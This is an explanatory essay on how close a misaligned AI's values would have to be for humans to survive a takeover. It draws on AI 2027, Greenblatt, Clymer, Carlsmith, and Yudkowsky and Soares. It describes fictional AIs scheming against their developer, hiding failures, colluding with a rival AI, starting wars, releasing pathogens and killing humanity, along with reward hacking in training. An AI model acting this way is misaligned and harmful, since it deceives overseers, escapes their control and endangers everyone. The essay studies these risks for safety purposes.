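# Near misses in AI takeover: how close an AI's values must be for humans to survive

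## What a near miss is, and the ways humans could be kept

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a near miss is an outcome in which an AI's values come close to what humans need but still fall short. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the intentions of their developers and other humans. Most work on takeover is about how likely it is and how to prevent it, but near misses raise the question of what would happen to humans afterwards and how much that would depend on the details of the AI's values.

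Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, averaging over the ways it might go, and would have around a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they show that someone can take the danger of takeover seriously and think that some humans would probably survive it, though this leaves open what their lives would be like.

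### Takeover, misalignment and drives

A takeover need not begin with violence or look like a takeover. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote to forecast the arrival of superhuman AI, leaders and managers keep doing their jobs for some time after the AIs have the real power. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes two cases that might otherwise count. In one, AIs acquire power by paying humans for it and largely keep their side of the deal. In the other, digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power. The definition would therefore exclude a society that sold its power for a comfortable retirement and received what it was promised, even if the people in it experienced something much like a gentle takeover.

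An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to instil. Misalignment comes in degrees, and only the more serious kind leads to takeover. In *AI 2027*, a fictional system called Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures but doesn't plot against anyone, while its successor, Agent-4, schemes against the company that built it.

A near miss can arise because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system line by line. They start with a large artificial neural network and train it on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well which words come next. Then they train it to respond to instructions, and later to complete long tasks. The system makes an attempt, a program or another AI scores it, and the training process adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company may also write down the goals and principles it wants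 the system to have, and train on that document too. Afterwards, it has no reliable way to look inside the system and check whether it adopted those goals and principles, and can only observe that its behaviour so far seems to fit them.

Much of the trouble comes from the scores used in training. A score tracks a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and training optimizes for the proxy instead. Developers may want honesty, for example, but outside a fairly narrow range of checkable claims, the training process can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only appear honest, so it rewards both. This can leave the AI with a drive to look honest. A drive here means one of several competing motives that training has left in an AI, such as a motive to finish tasks or to win approval.

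Drives can also begin as means to a goal and become goals themselves. *AI 2027* describes a system that at first gathers information and flatters people to be a better assistant. Reasoning from that goal every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes the reasoning but leaves the drives to gather information and flatter people.

The goals an AI will have after training are hard to predict. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, lists several candidates: the written goals, the goals the developers intended (which may not be the same), some unintended version of either, a desire for reward itself, and proxies that correlated with reward during training. A real system might hold several of these at once. In the scenario, Agent-4 has a "complicated mess" of drives, roughly to continue its AI research, grow in knowledge and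 influence, and avoid shutdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their account of how these drives form is speculation. Some evidence supports parts of it, including an OpenAI training run in which models hacked the system that graded them and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning.

If an AI has a mixture of a dozen drives of different strengths, some of them concerning people, we can at least ask whether slightly different strengths would have led it to spare humanity. That question would make little sense for an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi.

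### What could become of humans

The possible outcomes can stand in a rough order, from the one that preserves least of humanity to the one that preserves most:

1. Nobody survives, and the AI keeps nothing of them.
2. Only records remain, such as genomes or brain scans in storage.
3. Human-like creatures take the place of humans, as in the ending of *AI 2027*, where they stand to people as corgis stand to wolves.
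4. Living people survive in altered form, for instance with brains that the AI has rewired to approve of whatever it does.
5. The AI keeps people much as they are, but as pets, exhibits or captives.
6. People live comfortably, perhaps in great luxury, and have no power over what happens next.
7. People keep control.

Takeover rules out only the last of these. Everything from the human-like creatures to comfort without power counts as degraded survival, in which humans, or beings derived from them, continue to exist in a diminished form or without control over their lives.

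Which outcomes on this list count as survival depends partly on definitions. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent, so the rewired admirers in the fourth outcome have not survived. An upload, a person's brain scanned and run as software, counts as alive if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise as dead. A stored scan is only a record until something runs it. Greenblatt also doesn't count humans whom an AI might simulate or create later with no real descent from those now living. By this definition, an AI that killed everyone and then populated a planet with new humans would still have caused an extinction, though someone who cared only that humans exist might disagree.

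We also can't infer much from the order about how good each outcome would be for the people in it. Some kinds of captivity or alteration could be worse than death, as Greenblatt notes. An outcome also might not last. In *AI 2027*, humans enjoy an end to poverty and cures for most diseases in 2029, and the AI kills them in 2030. But it stores scans of their brains for "future study or revival", so even an outcome near the bottom of the list might later give way to a better one.

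The idea of machines keeping humans as pets is much older than modern AI. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the writer Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". A century later, Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying of computers that had gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* attributes to the founder of information theory a line that compares future humans to dogs and roots for the machines. The line combines two separate answers from his interview with Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, and he said he was rooting for the machines in reply to a question about chess computers.

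### Close values and close outcomes

The word "near" can describe an AI's values or the outcome, and one can be near without the other. Suppose a family goes away for a month and leaves its cat with a sitter who adores cats. She agrees with the family about nearly everything that makes a good life for a cat, but she puts its freedom a little above its safety, and they would do the reverse. So she leaves the back door open, and a car kills the cat. Although her values were close to the family's, the outcome was about as bad for them as it could be.

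Suppose the family had instead hired someone who dislikes cats and wants only the fee, which the family will pay if they come home to a healthy cat. This sitter's values are far from the family's, but the cat does fine, as they hoped, at least while the fee is on offer.

In a near miss in values, the AI's motives differ only slightly from motives under which humans would have been all right. A near miss in outcomes means that what happens to humans is close to what they need, whatever the cause. Neither distance has an agreed unit. For outcomes, a rough list like the one above may be enough. Values are harder to compare, since two AIs could have different drives, the same drives in different strengths, or drives that point at slightly different things. A difference that takes one word to describe might also take very different training to produce, so two sets of values could be close by description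 but far apart in the training they require.

### From "something human was left" to "everyone could have lived"

When an AI takeover ends with the AI keeping something human, people may infer that its values were nearly right, and therefore that a small change in them would have saved everyone.

This has some intuitive appeal. An AI with no interest in humans would be making an odd choice if it used a planet to build human-like creatures or house real people. And if an AI already has that interest, adjusting it seems easier than creating it from nothing. But the inference relies on two unstated steps.

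An AI might keep humans, or parts of them, for reasons other than valuing them for themselves. An AI with a drive for knowledge might store brain scans for the information they hold. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises the possibility that other powerful beings, such as aliens the AI eventually meets, would compensate it for keeping humans alive. Butler's letter contains a similar argument. He expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their livestock, because the machines could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human help. If an AI kept humans for reasons like these, their survival would be evidence of its needs or bargains, and would not show that it valued humans for themselves.

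The inference also assumes that an AI whose values are a little closer to human ones will treat humans a little better. The cat-lover with the open door is one reason to doubt this, and Greenblatt's list of ways a takeover could kill people includes another. Because humans are highly salient in an AI's training, the AI might end up with preferences specifically about humans, formed from proxies. Greenblatt treats this mainly as a hazard, since such an AI may want to do something to people that amounts to killing them, while an AI without such preferences would have no motive to single them out. Greenblatt puts the chance of many deaths from active motives to kill or transform people, whatever their source, at perhaps 8%, so the danger is minor by that estimate. Still, an AI with a stronger connection to humans is not necessarily safer, and some near misses in values might cause suffering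 that an indifferent AI never would.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, since "saved" could mean that humans survive, that they live well, or that the long-run future goes well. These may require different things of an AI. Cosmic resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach, are so vast that an AI could leave every living person healthy and content on Earth and still spend almost everything else on projects that no human would care about. Its values would be close enough to ours for the people alive at the time to live well, but perhaps not nearly close enough for the long-run future to go well.

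## The AI 2027 ending and other stories in which something human is kept

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is a good test of this inference because the AI in it kills every human but keeps things that resemble them. The scenario splits in October 2027, after staff at OpenBrain, a fictional company leading the race to build advanced AI, find signs that the company's AI, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the race ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and humans remain in control.

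### From Agent-4's drives to the creatures

Agent-4 trains mostly on long, difficult tasks that large groups of its copies work on together, and only a small part of its training aims at honesty. It develops drives that suit this work, such as writing code that runs, spotting problems quickly and making good use of limited computing power. It also has less explicit drives towards knowledge and power. A footnote to *AI 2027* describes its goals as roughly a wish to keep doing what it often did in training, including "impressing various automated evaluation systems".

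Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans want. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to most people's concern for the preferences of insects. Agent-4 treats the company's written goals and principles, which the scenario calls the Spec, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations, and complies only as far as it has to.

OpenBrain then has Agent-4 do most of the work of designing its successor, Agent-5. The company wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, while Agent-4 wants it to serve Agent-4, but Agent-4 doesn't know exactly what it wants. Its drives conflict, and it can't easily tell which are its real goals and which are urges it would give up on reflection. It postpones the question by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which means gathering power and resources and removing threats, so that Agent-4 can later grow and flourish in whatever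 way it settles on.

Agent-5 is therefore like a trustee whose job is to make an estate large and secure for an heir who hasn't yet decided what to do with it. The trustee has no instruction to keep the old tenants, even though the heir might one day have wanted them to stay.

Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government, and by the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to control their future. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in its place. The two AIs have different misaligned goals but agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish but actually carries out a compromise between the two AIs.

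In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues liken Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, a generation with the power to shape all later ones as it pleases. If a few minds hold that kind of power, small differences in what they want at that moment could matter for a very long time.

At first Consensus-1 has no need to hurt anyone. It cares a lot about succeeding reliably and keeps gathering power before it acts, so the humans enjoy their year of luxury. By early 2030 its factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. It builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then decides people are too much of an impediment. It kills them in mid-2030, and robots scan their brains.

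In this account, the AI removes humans because they are in the way and it has no drive that weighs against doing so. It need not hate them or want them dead for its own sake. It also had the resources to work around them. According to another footnote, if Earth were special to Agent-4, the AIs could preserve it and take their materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead.

By 2035, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders doing impressive research cover the planet. This is Agent-4's idea of utopia, and it includes engineered creatures that take the place of people. They sit in office-like surroundings all day, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. Their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, most likely its old habit of trying to impress whatever graded its work.

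### What the footnotes change

The scans and the creatures are the main human things left at the end, and the footnotes make both of them harder to interpret.

Kokotajlo and colleagues remark of the scans, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died", and then add a second "Arguably". The remark is partly a joke, but the scenario leaves revival open. If the scans hold everything that matters about a person, the AI could in principle bring nearly everyone back, but it would need a reason to. Curiosity might be reason enough to store and study the scans, but not to run them as living people, let alone give those people lives they would want. In the scenario's 2035, the scans are still stored in a memory bank with the genomes of other animals and plants.

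In its footnote on the creatures, *AI 2027* repeats that Agent-4 followed the principles in the Spec, such as honesty and harmlessness, only as a means to other ends. If Agent-4 never valued harmlessness for itself, the creatures are not a sign that some of that value survived. They point to a drive for approval, which need not favour real humans over anything else that approves. In the comments on *AI 2027* at LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader instead saw "partial alignment" with humanity's goals in Agent-4 and proposed to build on it. Humans could negotiate in advance for a small population to regain control of Earth in 2100, say, and of the solar system in 3000.

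### Was killing everyone a mistake?

Another LessWrong reader asked the authors two harder questions, the first about training. The reader accepted that Agent-4 might end up with a messy set of drives, since humans and current AIs have messy drives too. But the reader argued that current AIs' drives cover much more than research and are entangled with human values and ethics, even if only shallowly. An AI's training text is full of art, literature and philosophy, including good arguments against killing everyone. Agent-4 may have stopped believing in the Spec, but the Spec is only one company's document, and rejecting it is far from rejecting all human values. The reader therefore asked at what point a principle like "don't kill all the humans" drops out, and why.

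The reader also asked why the AIs would kill all the humans and then make human-like creatures. Agent-4 still has much to work out about what it wants when it designs Agent-5, and the world it finally gets contains something roughly human-shaped. That makes the decision to kill all the humans look "almost like a mistake". Yet Agent-5 is supposed to be reliably aligned to Agent-4, so it shouldn't do anything that Agent-4 would regret on reflection. The drive for excited office workers may be a fetish unrelated to Agent-4's other goals. Even then, the reader argued, it would be more efficient to take power from humans and leave them alive than to kill them and engineer imitations afterwards.

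The authors replied that they were very uncertain about what goals AIs would have. They had depicted "a fairly grim outcome", in which training leaves AIs with no concern for the welfare of living humans, or only concern that something else can override. They gave two examples of how an AI's ethics might fail to protect people. An AI that judged actions purely by the total good they produce might accept killing everyone to make industrial growth 0.01% faster, because faster growth would let it reach more galaxies in the long run. An AI with a moral rule against killing might find a loophole. It could deploy Agent-5, treat the deaths as a side effect nobody could have foreseen, and consider itself blameless.

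These examples suggest that the point in training the reader asked about may not exist. The principle could survive training and still fail, because a larger consideration outweighs it or the AI finds an interpretation that avoids it. Something similar happens to honesty in the scenario. Training gradually broadens what counts as honest until a convenient turn of phrase is no longer a lie, and it also changes how much honesty weighs against finishing a task. If the same thing happened to "harmless", the AI might keep using the word long after its new meaning had stopped protecting people.

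Both examples are also near misses in values, in which everyone dies even though neither AI is indifferent to ethics. One AI has a rule against killing with a loophole, which is very close, at least by description, to the same rule without one. The other judges actions by their total consequences, a human moral view that some philosophers hold.

The reply was less helpful on the second question, but the ending can be partly defended. The creatures might suit Agent-4 better than people would, since few humans would happily spend all day approving of things like particle colliders. A limited number of them would also take up much less room than billions of people with cities and farms. And Agent-4 leaves securing the world to a trustee with much simpler goals, which then compromises with a rival, so Agent-4 doesn't do the killing itself.

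This makes the ending coherent, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An AI that was unsure what it wanted could have moved some people to a reserve and decided later. The scans keep some of that option open, but if Agent-4 eventually found that it valued the unbroken lives of the original people, the scans couldn't restore them. So the story also requires either that Agent-4 wouldn't have cared about the original people even after reflecting on its values, or that the AIs acting for it didn't consider that it might.

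The authors also conceded that it was "quite plausible" that Agent-4, and Agent-5 by extension, would care enough about current humans, and in the right ways, to keep almost all of them alive. These people might even have decent lives, though very weird and powerless ones. The story would be much the same up to the ending, which would be dystopian or utopian depending on the details of the AIs' values. If that is right, people in the scenario's 2029 would have had little way of telling which ending was coming, because they would have seen the same cures and luxury either way.

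### The range of goals the authors considered

Kokotajlo's goals supplement to AI 2027 helps show how particular the choice of Agent-4's drives was. It sorts the goals an AI might have into six classes. Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely each class was to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, Agent-4's predecessor. Their figures total more than 100% because several classes can feature at once.

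| Class of goal | What the AI would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The Spec as worded | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended | What the developers meant, even where the Spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | Some parts of the Spec or the intentions, or a distorted reading of them | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | High scores, or whatever would earn them | 50% | 5% | 20% |
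| Proxies | Things that went along with high scores in training, including widely useful ones such as knowledge and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | For example, conclusions of its own moral reasoning, or the behaviour of AIs in science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Agent-4's drives are mostly proxies. To show how an AI might acquire one, Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the corner. Both goals had earned the same scores in training, so the scores did not favor either one.

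An AI that adopts an unintended version of the Spec fails differently, because it still thinks in the Spec's terms. Suppose the Spec tells an AI to act in humanity's best interests, but most of its training rewards it for finishing the company's tasks. If it often stopped to consider whether those tasks were good for humanity, it would finish fewer of them. Training would therefore favour an AI that believed the company's work was what humanity needed.

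The goals can also combine in two ways. In a weighted compromise, the AI cares about several things all the time and trades them off, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Kokotajlo's example is someone who thinks only about their career until they come across a child drowning in a pond, and then makes large sacrifices to help. The three forecasters put the probability of an if-else compromise at 80%, 90% and 80%, and of a weighted one at 40%, 90% and 80%.

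If an AI gives humans a small weight in everything it does, the obvious way to save more of them is to increase that weight. With an if-else compromise, where the AI considers humans only in certain situations, the strength of its concern may matter less than which situations trigger it. Such an AI might refuse outright to release a weapon on a city, yet never consider people while its factories slowly made the planet unlivable. Making its concern much stronger might save nobody if the trigger stayed that narrow, but a slightly broader trigger could save everyone.

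The percentages are guesses, and the forecasters disagree widely. Kokotajlo put the chance that reward would feature prominently at 50%, and Larsen put it at 5%. But all of them gave at least 40% to an unintended version of the Spec or the developers' intentions, and at least 50% to the "other" class, which could include moral ideas from the training text. An AI with proxies and practically no concern for humans is less likely than the figures for proxies alone suggest. However, the estimates are for Agent-3, and in the scenario the heavier training of Agent-4 erodes more of what the developers wanted.

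### Survivors in captivity

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is a story in which some actual humans survive. An AI called U3 takes over research at its developer and secretly develops misaligned goals. It gains control of the company's infrastructure and spreads to rival countries. To break human resistance, it uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases pathogens that cause society to collapse. It builds up industry at hidden bases with human collaborators until it outstrips what remains of the world's governments. In the end, it confines the few survivors to managed environments.

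In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people after they have lost all power, when they are merely in the way, whereas U3 in Clymer's story kills them in order to take power, while they can still resist. The number of survivors in Clymer's story therefore depends partly on how much of a threat humans were, and a change in circumstances could have affected the death toll as much as a change in values. An AI with the same drives but a stronger starting position might not have needed the war or the pathogens, and far more people might have survived to live in the managed environments.

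An AI could also keep people captive for very different reasons. It might care about them a little, find them interesting, think it may need them later, or consider killing the last few not worth the trouble. If it cared more, it might give the survivors better homes or let them go, but if it were more curious, it might run more experiments on them. If we knew only that it kept some people in enclosures, we couldn't tell which small change in its drives would have helped them.

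*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* in which several companies stay close in the AI race, and humans keep Earth under a bargain over space.

### Coherence and likelihood

A story can show that an outcome is coherent, meaning that a certain set of drives could lead to it without contradiction. A single coherent case is enough to refute a general rule. If the race ending is coherent, an AI can fill offices with human-like creatures without caring about any human, so the presence of something human at the end doesn't prove that the AI's values were nearly right. The LessWrong reader's second question challenged the story's coherence and found a weak point.

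A story can't show how likely its outcome is. Every detail an author adds makes the whole less probable, even though it often makes the story more convincing. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These precautions can weed out implausible steps in politics or business, but they help much less with predicting the plans of an AI that is smarter than all the participants. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare that task to predicting the moves of a far better chess player, and they describe their scenario as "one of many possible futures".

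For each fate in these stories, we can still ask which change in the AI's drives would have altered it if everything else had stayed the same. One useful candidate is care for existing people, meaning a drive for the people now alive to get what they themselves want.

| Scenario | Relevant drive | Fate of humans | Change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending: living people | Research, growth and power, with almost no concern for humans | The AI kills them when they get in its way | Care for existing people that other drives can't override |
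| *AI 2027*, race ending: brain scans | Probably knowledge | The scans stay in storage | A wish for the people scanned to live again |
| *AI 2027*, race ending: creatures | Probably approval | Engineered creatures take the place of humans | A need for approval from existing people, freely given |
| The milder ending the authors find plausible | Some care for current humans | Almost everyone lives, in strange and powerless conditions | Valuing human control as well as human welfare |
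| Clymer | Hidden misaligned goals | Most die, and a few live in managed environments | An aversion to killing strong enough to rule out the war and the pathogens |

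## Why an AI that likes human behaviour may not keep humans

An AI that likes something humans do may have a reason to keep them, but it also has a reason to look for something that does it better. At the end of *AI 2027*, for example, engineered creatures spend their days approving of an AI's projects. People can approve of things too, so the AI apparently liked something that humans do, but the creatures do it instead.

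### How a drive for approval could lead away from people

Companies train AI models partly on human approval. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that this approval typically comes from brief, isolated interactions, although people use the models over long periods. The software engineer who blogs as aphyr gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT-4o, for which the company trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations. People loved the resulting model, and it led to several wrongful death lawsuits.

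Approval is a proxy for serving people well, so training on it might give an AI a drive for the signs of approval themselves, such as praise, high ratings and delighted replies. During training, these signs come only from people or from programs that stand in for them, so the AI may never have to learn that they should come from a human.

While the AI is weak, it can get more approval only by giving better answers or by flattering people more. After a takeover it would have far more options, and it could look for whatever produces the most signs of approval from a given amount of matter and energy. That would probably not be an ordinary human, since people sleep, get bored, change the subject and sometimes dislike good work. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and raise children, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that also made them the best possible source of approval.

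A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is something that triggers a drive more strongly than the drive's natural object does. In a well-known example, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own, even though the egg was far too big for an oystercatcher to have laid. The bird does care about eggs, but caring more would only make it sit on the wrong one more stubbornly.

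People have superstimuli as well. *Irresistible by Design* (Mishra, 2025) treats AI companions as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use artificial sweeteners as an example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness, which used to lead them to food with calories, and humans then invented sweeteners without any.

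The book also contains several versions of a story about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander retells them in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. In the first, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a toy example and far too simple to come true, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat with it around the clock and express constant delight. In the second, it prefers synthetic chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has built to be always engaged and delighted. In the third, certain strange inputs trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any real conversation, and its artificial partners send it those inputs forever.

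All three versions of Mink could want engagement equally strongly, but they differ in what counts as engagement. The first needs humans, the second needs something that chats like a human, and the third needs hardly anything human at all. The creatures in *AI 2027* are most like the synthetic chat partners, so the AI might replace them for the same reason it would replace humans. For an AI to keep them, its drive must be specific enough that a recording of applause won't satisfy it, but loose enough not to require people. Training could conceivably produce such a drive. A slightly more specific one might have required actual people, though the AI might have kept them in cages like Mink's.

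### A worked example

Suppose an AI that has taken over cares only about approval. To use invented numbers, an ordinary person gives it 0.6 units of approval a year, and an engineered creature that takes the same resources to keep gives it 1.0. The AI then gains 0.4 units a year for every person it replaces. It will keep the original people only if replacing them would take more resources than the gain is worth, or if it also values each person's being an original at more than 0.4 units a year.

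Killing people and then designing and growing creatures to replace them would take some effort, but only once, while the AI would gain the extra 0.4 units every year. If the effort of replacing one person were equivalent to losing 10 units of approval, the AI would make up the loss in 25 years. An impatient AI that discounted the future at 5% a year would value all the later gains at only 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 units now, so it would keep the people. An AI that planned in centuries would replace them, and even the impatient one might do so later, once better technology made replacement easier.

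Now suppose that the AI's developers had somehow made it like approval more, or had given it a premium for originals.

| What the AI values | Value of an ordinary person | Value of an engineered creature | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0.6 | 1.0 | Creatures |
| Approval, twice as strongly | 1.2 | 2.0 | Creatures |
| Approval, plus a premium of 0.3 for originals | 0.9 | 1.0 | Creatures |
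| Approval, plus a premium of 0.5 for originals | 1.1 | 1.0 | People |
| Approval, twice as strongly, plus a premium of 0.5 for originals | 1.7 | 2.0 | Creatures |

For people to survive, the premium has to be more than 0.4*w*, where *w* is the strength of the AI's drive for approval. A stronger drive therefore requires a larger premium. In the last row of the table, people do not survive because the drive is stronger, though the same premium would have saved them if it were weaker.

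An AI with a premium of 0.39 replaces everyone, while one with a premium of 0.41 replaces no one. So if the premium was just below the threshold, slightly different drives would have spared humanity. But someone who saw only the creatures that replaced humans could infer no more than that the premium was too low, and it may well have been zero.

People also differ in how much they approve of things. Someone who gave the AI 0.9 units would need a premium of only 0.1, so an AI with a premium of 0.2 would keep anyone who gave more than 0.8 and replace the rest. The AI could instead let only the most enthusiastic people have children. After enough generations, it would have something like its creatures without having killed anyone.

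The example leaves out some things that could help people. The AI might want approval from many different kinds of mind. It might also get little from approval it had designed itself, just as most of us would get little from a compliment we had scripted. In that case, the creature's 1.0 would be too high. A need for approval that existing people give freely would protect them much better than a need for approval in general, but it is a more specific drive, and ordinary training on approval has no obvious way to select for it.

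### Liking a pattern and caring about someone

An AI that valued original humans far more than copies might still disregard what those humans want. A collector will pay far more for an original painting than for a perfect copy, but may then lock it in a vault. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar possibility in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book. An AI that valued its history might preserve people's brains in amber, or just keep a digital file recording how their atoms were arranged.

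The AI in the worked example likes a pattern. It wants things that approve of it to exist, whichever individuals they are. Caring about existing people, by contrast, means caring about those particular individuals. An engineered creature can fit the AI's pattern better than a person does, but replacing your sister with one wouldn't give her what she wants from her life.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used cows to explain the difference in an online exchange with Soares. If people only had preferences about the aesthetics of cows, they could satisfy them better with "highly optimized cow-shaped objects". Christiano thinks people also care a little about actual cows getting what they want. In his view, people try to understand cows' preferences and to avoid doing anything the cows would regard as crazy and perverse if they understood it. He argues that people kill cows because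 doing so meaningfully helps them achieve something else, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small reason.

We can recognise both motives in people, even if the number of cattle they slaughter every year makes it fair to doubt how much this care amounts to. Someone who enjoys the sight of cows on a distant hill would be just as happy with convincing models, but someone who worries about whether the cows have enough water would not.

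In the essay *Being Nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI could be dangerous even if it valued something better than paperclips. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of a misaligned AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An AI that wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe would also have a use for the atoms in human bodies, because bodies produce pleasure very inefficiently. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of an AI that wanted almost any ideal arrangement of matter, because existing creatures are unlikely to match it.

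He describes niceness as responding directly to the preferences of the agents one deals with. He takes his example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to extremely slow-moving aliens. The aliens have something like factory farming, and Fridman would want their society to be very different, but he eventually agreed that he wouldn't just slaughter them all while escaping. A nice agent treats the aliens' wish not to die as a reason not to kill them, even if they aren't beautiful, useful or good company, though other reasons might outweigh it.

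A nice agent doesn't have to do whatever others want, either. Carlsmith rejects an ethics based entirely on other agents' preferences, partly because some of those agents could be sadists. His more modest standard includes not killing or oppressing others, and helping them on their own terms when this takes little effort. He also imagines a society like ours that contains a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on making paperclips. Liberal neighbours would leave them alone, even if they found this strange.

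Niceness in Carlsmith's sense may be roughly what humans would need from an AI after a takeover. A nice AI could think human life a poor use of matter, and enjoy nothing people did, but still leave them enough matter to live on. So an AI that was nice but bored by humans could be much safer than one that loved human applause.

If so, saving humans may take a different kind of drive. A stronger liking for approval would make people more valuable to the AI, but it would make creatures more valuable still. Creatures can't satisfy a care for existing people, however efficient they are, because that care is about what happens to particular individuals. It's hard to say whether adding it would be a small change. The change takes only a few words to describe, since the AI has to value "these people" instead of "things like these". But training that rewards approval from anybody gives an AI little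 reason to learn the difference. The care also might not extend to people who don't exist yet, in which case everyone now alive could be safe while the AI did as it liked with later generations.

A rule against certain actions could also stop an AI from replacing people, whatever patterns it liked. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs need exactly the right values only if they optimise long-term outcomes extremely hard. He puts more hope in AIs that reject dangerous actions, such as seizing power, even if their tastes are quite alien. He grants that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its aversions don't rule out. An AI averse to killing might, for instance, stop people from having children and wait for them to die out.

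### Whether humans would be the best pets

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it overwhelmingly likely that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call the alternatives niche scenarios. They also argue that humans would not survive just because an AI liked something about them. According to a student's summary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (Dineen, 2026), they reject the idea that an AI would keep humans as pets, on the grounds that humans are flawed.

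The supplement develops the argument with an AI that loves symmetry. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that humans are fairly symmetrical and make a lot of symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. But the AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, and it could build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than human civilisation does. Even if the AI had such a peculiar notion of symmetry that humans did extremely well by it, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical one repeatedly or to engineer improved ones. It would also have no reason to let them roam freely, since it could keep more of them if it used fewer resources on each, and they would probably end up in farms.

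For an AI's liking for human behaviour to end well for us, then, humans would have to satisfy it better than anything else could, the people now alive would have to satisfy it better than any other humans could, and they would have to satisfy it best when healthy and free. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is too many coincidences to hope for. They apply the same reasoning to truth, beauty and curiosity, since an AI that found human minds fascinating could still build more fascinating ones. Their argument is partly a response to xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, whose plan for human survival they describe as making an AI that cares about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans supply plenty of both.

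The best evidence for this argument is how people treat chickens. People haven't found a more efficient way to make eggs, so hens still exist in huge numbers. But farmers have bred them to lay faster, and factory farms keep many of them in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Breeders have given some meat chickens breasts so large that the birds can't walk. People press farms to treat chickens better, but only because they also care about the chickens themselves.

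An AI with more attractive motives might also prefer a modified version of us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with drives a bit like curiosity and conservationism, which preserves humanity but edits us to be more palatable. They point out that people who love nature might do much the same to mosquitoes that kill children, if they could.

The argument is less convincing for pets than for hens. People who love a dog don't usually trade it in when a better one becomes available. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) lists clothes, toys and advanced surgical procedures among the things owners buy for their dogs, and a liking for a pattern doesn't easily explain the surgery. A healthy puppy would probably cost less than a new hip for an old dog, and it would be more fun to play with. The owner pays for the hip because the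 puppy would be a different dog. An AI attached to people in this way would value the originals more than replacements, possibly much more.

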